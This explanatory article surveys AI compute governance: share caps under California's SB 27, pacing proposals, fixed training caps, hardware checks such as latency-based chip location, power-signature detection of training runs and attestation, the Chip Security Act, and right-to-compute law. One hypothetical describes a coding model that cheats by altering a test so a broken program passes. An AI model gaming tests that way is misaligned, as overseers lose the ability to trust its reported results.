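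Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they also make some of the most serious criticisms of it. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its AI research with smaller ones. They think a new model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

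The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, which would permit the kind of recalculation that turned 28 percent into 17 percent. For the first 18 months of the cap, neither an independent verifier nor the regulator could audit the figures. Only the attorney general could bring a case. The civil fine for each violation and each day would be up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

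Congress could overrule California before much of this takes effect. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a stricter competing package, introduced in Sacramento the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### What Amodei asks for

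Amodei's two essays did a lot to popularize the idea of "pacing" AI, but neither of his lists of proposals includes a cap on computing power. The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

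In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei names five principles for legislation. Three concern what companies must check and show to others: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are pacing the frontier and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Either could lead to a limit on computing power, but a speed limit could just as well be a waiting period. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

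He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Neither step limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Smaller-scale research continues, and chips that would have trained the new model can do other work during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This small modeled effect is a good argument for looking at a company's whole allocation of computing power instead of one training run.

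### Absolute caps

People who want to stop the largest training runs have mostly proposed fixed limits on computing power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested limits for both training and running AI in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. PauseAI, a campaign group, would ban large training runs unless the developer could guarantee that the model was safe. In its paper on building a "pause button", the group looks for points in the chip supply chain where governments could enforce such a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

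| Proposal | Cap on training | Other limits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system | About the size of the leading models of late 2026 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, unless safe | | About half the computation used to train GPT-4 |
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model; monitoring from 10^22 | Less than a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 |

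Aguirre's cap would stop companies from using much more computing power for training than they already have, while MIRI's would forbid them from repeating training runs from 2023. MIRI's treaty would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 FLOP, so someone who kept a cluster just below the limit could do little large-scale training with it alone.

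A 15 percent share cap would have left OpenAI about 255,000 of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025. If it had used that whole allowance for one training run, it could have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in about four months. A share cap on its own would not prevent a training run as large as any so far. Aguirre's cap on training runs would stop a larger one, but would let the company run as many small experiments as it liked on all its chips.

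Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap just as they weaken a fixed threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and get results that once took eight times as much computation. MIRI's draft addresses this by also banning research toward superintelligence. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because some of the research needs only a few people and a small cluster.

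The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Because the ban targets a result, enforcers would still need a way to detect a forbidden project before it succeeded, and records of computing power are an obvious candidate.

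### Two projects that are hard to classify

Any rule about what computing power is used for has to separate capability research from safety research, but many projects are both. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety research and also made chatbots far more useful.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want restrictions on these activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their work to avoid them, and want experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet these conditions, but would leave companies no reason to spend their remaining computing power on safety. So they exempt some work, including narrow safety activities, but would rather count harmless work as capability research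 than exempt capability research by mistake.

Suppose a company finds that its coding model cheats, for example by altering a test so that a broken program passes. A team uses the equivalent of 20,000 H100s to train it not to. The model becomes more honest, which is a safety gain. It also becomes a better programmer, since it must now write programs that work. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the whole project is capability research. If the company had a million H100-equivalents and a 15 percent cap on such research, the project would use more than an eighth of the allowance. A manager might well prefer to use that computing power for a new model and tolerate some cheating.

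Suppose another team builds thousands of simulated computer networks and runs a new model on them to find out whether it can break in. Testing for a dangerous ability is safety work, but the same networks would also make excellent training material, because software can check whether an attack succeeded. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log mixes testing and training by listing a script for evaluations next to a set of environments for reinforcement learning.

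The hacking test is easier to classify, because the right label depends on how the company uses the results. If the log records how the results are used and the company later uses them in training, an auditor can reclassify the test. That could happen months after the company published its report, so the company would have to correct old figures. Tracking later use doesn't help classify the cheating project, because the same change in the model produces both the safety benefit and the capability benefit.

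In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies use minimum shares of their computing power for certain purposes. For example, they might use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety work, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and outputs from the safety work, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether each project really was safety research. Publication would also make any discovery from this work much less valuable to the company, because its competitors could read about it.

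Publication would suit the project on cheating, because other developers could copy the fix. It would be a bad idea for the hacking test, whose outputs might include working attacks. The exceptions would have to cover such cases, which would give a company that wanted to hide capability research an incentive to call it too dangerous to publish.

### Relabeling and outsourcing

A company under a cap has a strong incentive to classify research as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because each team has a reason to describe its own project as safety work, and the company's total gradually becomes inaccurate. They propose that companies publish disclosures where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. Directors tend to check the source of figures they are liable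 for.

Large developers could also move their research to other companies. Lifland and colleagues note that under SB 27 a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without a waiting period, and the research would not count toward the developer's cap. The developer would report the computing power as serving a customer. If the start-up then sold its findings back, the developer would have avoided both the waiting period and the cap. A rule could cover customers who do AI research above a certain scale, but the developer would then have to look into what its customers are doing, and some pay it not to keep their transcripts.

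Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its share caps, though he supported other provisions.

### Lost benefits

Slower AI progress could mean later cures and slower economic growth. The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes these drawbacks seriously and proposes pacing AI development only under certain conditions. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and would push companies to move resources away from them only once they crossed a threshold. Those resources could go toward spreading existing AI. In Dean and Larsen's example, the computing power for customers more than doubles, so people would get more use of current AI but wait longer for more advanced systems.

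How customers are affected also depends on where safety research gets its chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides a growing stock of chips among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe, with limits on how much service it can take from customers and how long it can delay each capability. Taking chips from customers does not delay new capabilities, while taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

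In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. These results are better evidence for a minimum share of computing power for safety research than against a cap on capability research, because the model limits long delays from the outset, and supporters of pacing want long delays. The starting risks are also assumptions.

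### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a cap that binds only American companies raises the same worry. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers alone had brought more than twice as many chips into China by the end of 2025 as OpenAI could have used for capability research under a 15 percent cap.

In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is a fair point about companies that are behind, but it weakens as China nears the lead, since a company that has caught up no longer needs to copy. Lifland and colleagues see domestic limits as a first step toward an international agreement, and a one-year delay would be easier to defend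 if the two governments were negotiating such an agreement.

An agreement would create a new danger if companies kept buying chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes an AI Futures Project plan under which the United States and China would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion while building up huge amounts of computing power, because if the deal broke down, the explosion would be much faster than without a deal. A share cap has a smaller version of this problem, because the chips that serve customers can also do research. If a court suspended the cap, the company in Dean and Larsen's example could raise its research share from 20 percent back to 66 percent as quickly as its engineers could reassign the chips.

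## Checking a computation without reading its data

A rule about computation is only useful if someone can check what a company computed. The simplest check would be to have inspectors read the code, the training data and the outputs. But a leading developer's training code is among its most valuable secrets, and its data may include private conversations with millions of customers. Few companies would willingly accept this, and a leak could do more harm than the rule prevented.

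Inspectors can learn a good deal without that access, from the electricity that chips use and the signals they exchange. They may want to know:

- where the chips are
- how many are running
- what kind of work they are doing
- whether a training run that a developer has declared is the one that took place

An export rule may need only the location, whereas a law with a training threshold may need all four.

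### Where the chips are

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. It could be in Malaysia, but it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

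A slow reply proves much less. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route. A chip in Malaysia on a busy network might take 40 milliseconds to answer, but a chip in Beijing could answer in the same time. Inspectors therefore need servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

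According to TechSpot, former engineer Tim Fist told reporters that this method can identify the country a chip is in. That is mostly enough for export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, prototypes also run on H100s, though both sources argue for mandatory location checks.

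### How many chips are running

Cloud companies' bills show how much computing a developer used on rented chips. When a developer owns its chips, an inspector can start with the electricity meter. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours, which would use almost 100 gigawatt-hours at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. A site that used 10 gigawatt-hours in a year can't have done that run on H100s during the year. A site that used 200 could have, but it might have used the electricity to serve customers instead. The inspector also has to know which chips are installed, because newer ones do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

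A meter on the chip would be more precise. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations and memory use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to mislead an inspector. James Petrie has designed small security blocks that each hold an allowance, which shrinks as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects a properly protected version would need more room.

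Such meters are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work began now, regulators could rely on the meters between 2032 and the end of 2034.

### What kind of work they are doing

Training tends to follow a regular rhythm because the chips process one batch of data after another and update the parameters after each. In a large run they also stop to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving users is less regular because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, suggests that inspectors could also look for large numbers of chips working steadily near full speed and for distinctive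 patterns of network traffic.

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest training. Several experiments have since addressed this.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Some runs trained models, while others answered questions, mined cryptocurrency or rendered video. Software that had learned from labeled examples recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other runs. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest of the cases in which the researchers had disguised the training.

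These readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so an inspector might prefer an independent instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Parameter updates were the easiest part of training to recognize.

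Putting a probe on every chip would be a big job in a data center with 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter could be enough for a whole site. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The method detects the rhythm of power use, so other machines with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It still needs testing at a real data center.

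*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns what a chip's declared work looks like in its supply current and flags anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the method depends on recording every kind of permitted work beforehand. When the recordings covered only one kind, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle.

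Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem at scale. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips are secretly training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's software recognized 98.9 percent of training runs, so it would flag about 989 of those chips. It would also flag 3.06 percent of the other 99,000, or about 3,030, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably do better by looking for many chips that behave alike, since a large training run synchronizes thousands of chips.

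None of these methods shows why a company is training a model. Training a coding model not to cheat would look much like training it to write better code. The methods could therefore help enforce a limit on training, but not a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research.

Power readings can also reveal more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models. Their method worked almost as well with one in every 256 readings, so a regulator could require coarse recordings that reveal less.

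### Whether the declared training run took place

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking training runs with saved snapshots. Software built into each chip would occasionally save the model parameters held in the chip's memory and compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if any parameter changes. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but it prevents the developer from later presenting a different model as the one that was on the chip.

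The developer would also declare its training runs and keep the data, settings and full snapshots for each. An inspector could then pick a snapshot and repeat the training from there to the next one. If the declaration is true, the result should match the developer's next snapshot, apart from small rounding differences. The inspector needs to repeat only part of the run. For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 1 percent would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed.

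Random sampling also makes it practical to look for runs that a developer has not declared. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s declares that it used all of them to serve customers for the whole year, but it used 5,000 of them to train a model for 73 days. At 40 percent of full speed, those 5,000 would have completed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold.

The company's chips worked for 36.5 million chip-days during the year (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). The hidden training took 365,000 of them, or 1 percent. An inspector who picks one chip-day at random and examines its snapshots has a 99 percent chance of missing the training. As with the random sample of research projects in an allocation report, the chance of finding it at least once in n picks is 1 − 0.99^n.

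| Chip-days examined | Chance of finding the hidden training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The inspector can therefore be fairly sure of finding the hidden run after examining 300 of the 36.5 million chip-days. This assumes that the company can't predict which ones the inspector will choose, and that a snapshot from the hidden run is recognizable as undeclared. The number of checks needed depends on the share of work the company has hidden, and hardly at all on the company's size. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up less than 0.1% of the chip-days, so the inspector would need almost 4,000 checks for the same confidence. Sampling is much better at finding the large runs that most thresholds are meant to cover than at finding small ones.

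Repeating part of a training run still requires the real data and parameters. In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale, and suggests repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. He leaves developing secure and efficient procedures to future research.

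### How a chip can vouch for a program

A confidential-computing chip hides data from the machine's operator, and it can also prove to a regulator which program it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts in the chip's protected area, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with the key. The regulator can use this signed hash, called an attestation, to check remotely that the chip is genuine and the program is the one they expected.

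A hospital that wants to process patient records on a rented chip needs an attestation before it sends any data, because otherwise it can't know that the chip's protected area is real. The protection that stops the operator from reading the records should also stop the operator from changing the program while it runs. So if an answer arrives with a valid attestation, a regulator has good reason to believe that the approved program produced it.

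For example, a developer and a regulator could agree on a short program that reads a training log, adds up the computation and reports only whether the total exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would read the program without seeing the log. According to Ansari, other programs might show that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a prohibited dataset out of training, which a cloud company can't tell from its own records.

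An attestation doesn't show that the log was complete, so the regulator would still need evidence from meters, snapshots or inspections. Attesting a training run on thousands of chips is also harder than attesting a program on one. Ansari considers attestation for commercial customers nearly ready for use in regulation, but a version that could withstand a hostile owner with physical access to the chips still needs research.

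### Which methods are ready

Ansari's April 2026 study rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computation, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some appear at more than one level because they have several versions.

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; recognizing training when the operator cooperates; on-site inspections; export controls |
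| Near-term | Location checks by signal delay; chip registries; know-your-customer checks; commercial attestation |
| Needs research | On-chip metering; proof that a declared training run took place; attestation that resists a hostile owner; remote disabling |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; limits built into chips on how many can work together |

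The ratings come from a review of published work, not new tests, and the later experiments on recognizing training have added to the evidence. A government regulating cooperative companies at home can begin with records, meters and inspections, but two rival governments verifying a treaty would need the mechanisms that are furthest from ready. Ansari also warns that time may be short, because governments can require new features in most AI chips only while a few companies make them.

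Ansari's September study, *Beyond Training*, applies the same three categories and similar ratings to 20 mechanisms for governing inference. It finds that 15 of them rely on technology that commercial providers already use. Governments may not yet be able to rely on these mechanisms, since even the top rating doesn't require that. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. The ratings cover only commercial services, not models that people run on their own computers.

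One mechanism for inference is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five, but was more cautious about this one. Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends more on data than a power meter does, because a person or program has to read what the model writes about a user's request.

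### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering whether to require location checks or similar measures for exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes software, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism that could, as far as practicable, reliably show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.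 Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits might not be unannounced. Her second objection is a good one, because random sampling loses much of its value if a company knows when inspectors will come.

Chipmakers have given different impressions of whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who has designed chips and cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety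 Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that location checks by software were "technically feasible to develop".

NVIDIA already has a product with some of the necessary features. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence is also a service for owners who want to look after their chips, not a check that unwilling owners have to accept.

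The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add it and two other export-control bills in July. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that party leaders needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By December 9, the defense bill included language from all three (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

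### Older chips, manufacturers and remote disabling

New hardware requirements don't affect the millions of AI chips already in use. A software update could add location checks to some of them, including H100s, which have a suitable protected area. But the March text applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not by itself affect a smuggled chip that stays where it is.

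Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer, which creates the keys and writes much of the software. An American regulator may be comfortable relying on NVIDIA, but a Chinese one has reasons not to. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Chinese government also opposes measures such as location checks, and that NVIDIA worries about losing the trust of customers overseas. Using the inspectors' own power meters avoids some of this problem, which makes the meters attractive for an international agreement. Ansari suggests that such an agreement wouldn't need tamper-proof chips, as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find, as in nuclear inspections.

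The most contentious proposals would let someone disable a chip remotely. Before introducing a bill, Foster told Reuters he wanted regulators to stop chips without a proper export license from starting up. Another design that Ansari describes would cut a chip's performance to 1 percent when its license expired. Either could make smuggled chips nearly useless. But a mistake, or a thief with the right keys, could shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on. Countries that import chips would have to accept that a foreign government might be able to switch off their data centers, and Ansari expects many to refuse.

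The Chip Security Act avoids most of this danger. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. A government that only checks location can still fine a smuggler or refuse an exporter's next license without needing the power to turn chips off.

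## When oversight of private computing is justified

Officials need a good reason to check what a company computes, even if they are able to. Supporters of a "right to compute" think officials rarely have one. People are generally free to buy tools and experiment with them, and most owners of powerful computers do nothing wrong. On this view, the law should punish harmful conduct such as fraud and sabotage, whatever tools the culprit used, and not regulate computing itself.

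Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, imagine a family that needs official approval to run a powerful home server. They accept that California's vetoed SB 1047 targeted only the largest developers, but argue that once a state requires permission above one threshold, it can more easily regulate at any other. The old export limits on computers offer some reassurance, since officials kept raising them. But the fear has some basis, because MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at a tenth of the European Union's threshold.

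### Montana's law and its imitators

Montana put this objection into law in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its message. The act defines "computational resources" to cover almost anything that helps process information, including chips, software, sensors and analog devices.

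A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The act's examples are managing risks at critical infrastructure that AI controls and addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centers. The list is open-ended, so a court could add preventing a catastrophe.

Suppose a Montana city required a permit for any site with more than 100 AI chips. Normally, a court would ask little more than whether the rule was reasonable. Under the act, the city would have to prove that it needed the permit requirement and that, say, a noise limit would not be enough.

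A pending lawsuit will test how strict the act is. In October 2026, Missoula's city council broadened its definition of a data center to stop such sites from expanding in the city, closing what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, a local company, sued on November 4. Its lawyers argue that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). This is a good argument, because limits on noise and light would address those problems directly without restricting a quiet data center.

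The act has also made other officials hesitate. When residents of Yellowstone County protested a proposed 5,000-acre data center, the county was unsure whether it could legally regulate the project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair told Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*.

As of December 2026, Montana still appears to be the only state with such a law. New Hampshire's bill went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on June 10, as FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows, but the full House had not passed it by August, and it will lapse at the end of the year. South Carolina legislators have introduced a similar bill. More may follow, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative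 group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model bill essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

Supporters say right-to-compute laws protect small innovators as well as large companies. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) argues that they give people a way to challenge burdensome rules. NetChoice, an industry group, says the New Hampshire bill is "not a shield for bad actors". Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports critics' warnings that large corporations could benefit most, because the laws limit what states and towns can do about AI projects.

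The critics are probably right that the laws will constrain local governments more than state legislatures. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the legislature. Montana's definition of government includes the whole state, but an ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting one. Montana could therefore adopt its own version of California's SB 53, while Missoula has to defend its zoning in court. Neither state can restrict what Congress does.

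Both texts require companies whose AI systems control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, but the right to compute binds only government bodies. Apple can still decide which programs an iPhone runs, and an owner could not use Montana's act to refuse a computation that Apple wanted the phone to perform. Apple might even try to use the act against a state law that gave owners a right to refuse, which would be odd because the act rests partly on the right to own property. The act protects the use of computational resources by their owner "or invitees", and a phone maker could claim to be an invitee on its customers' phones.

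### Is computation speech?

Montana Senate Republicans said "Computation is speech" in their announcement of the act (Schmauch, *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*). US courts have accepted a narrower claim. In the 1990s, export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a license to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules and no new ruling followed.

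Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, many courts have since distinguished code that expresses ideas from code that only makes a machine work.

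Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that other programmers could read. A company that trains a model runs code on its chips and may show nobody the code or the result. It would have a stronger free speech claim for publishing the model's parameters than for using more chips.

Rules about the amount of computation also have a constitutional advantage over rules about data. American courts are most suspicious of laws that depend on what someone says, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on stock prices. Even if a court treated training as expression, it would probably apply a more lenient test than strict scrutiny and ask whether the rule served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models would have been easier to challenge, because it depended on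 the content of the training data.

### Records that a provider holds

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of things people can reasonably expect to keep private. Under the third-party doctrine, they lose most of this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialed, because he had conveyed them to the phone company. The chip-hours on a cloud bill are similar, since customers reveal them to the cloud provider by using its chips.

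*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of phone company records, which listed almost 13,000 locations for Timothy Carpenter's phone. The Court held that they needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals far less, and a developer chooses to rent the chips. Lu expects usage records to fall outside the Fourth Amendment and encrypted content to remain protected.

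Compute providers also have rights in their own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A law on compute providers could avoid this problem by letting them challenge a demand before complying.

A company can also become the government's agent, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches. Google must report any images of child sexual abuse it finds, but no federal law makes it look for them, so an appeals court held in 2020 that its scans were private searches. Similarly, Lu notes that the customer rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to look for them. A law that made Amazon search its customers' training data would be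 much harder to defend. Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has seen.

### Forced disclosure and forced decryption

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the government may require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report that a customer used a certain amount of computing power at a certain time would pass this test. A requirement to judge whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might fail, because it calls for an opinion that the provider may have no way of forming.

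Developers could raise a similar objection to reports about themselves. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with content such as hate speech, since the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested subjects. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are harder to classify because they combine facts, such as a company's testing schedule, with judgments that are partly opinion, such as the level of risk it considers acceptable.

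In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to bypass the security of an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino. Apple objected, partly because it considered this compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way before a court could settle the dispute, which Bernabei and colleagues say left the legal question unresolved.

Lu argues that Congress could not force cloud companies to build a back door into all their encrypted services. One of her reasons is that encryption code expresses a company's commitment to privacy. That reason is too broad, since a carmaker that advertises its commitment to safety could say the same about its brakes. She argues more convincingly that a back door would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, and that the people building those models could add their own encryption.

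### Testing the line between metrics and content

Lu concludes that governments may require objective measurements, such as the computing power used or the length of a training run, but should not force access to encrypted content. This distinction works well for cloud bills but less well for some newer ways of checking a computation.

Power readings are objective, but detailed ones might reveal a model's design. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the device recorded only heat. The ruling depended heavily on the privacy of the home, so a data center would get less protection. Still, it shows that an objective measurement can be a search, so any limit on oversight should depend on how much a measurement reveals.

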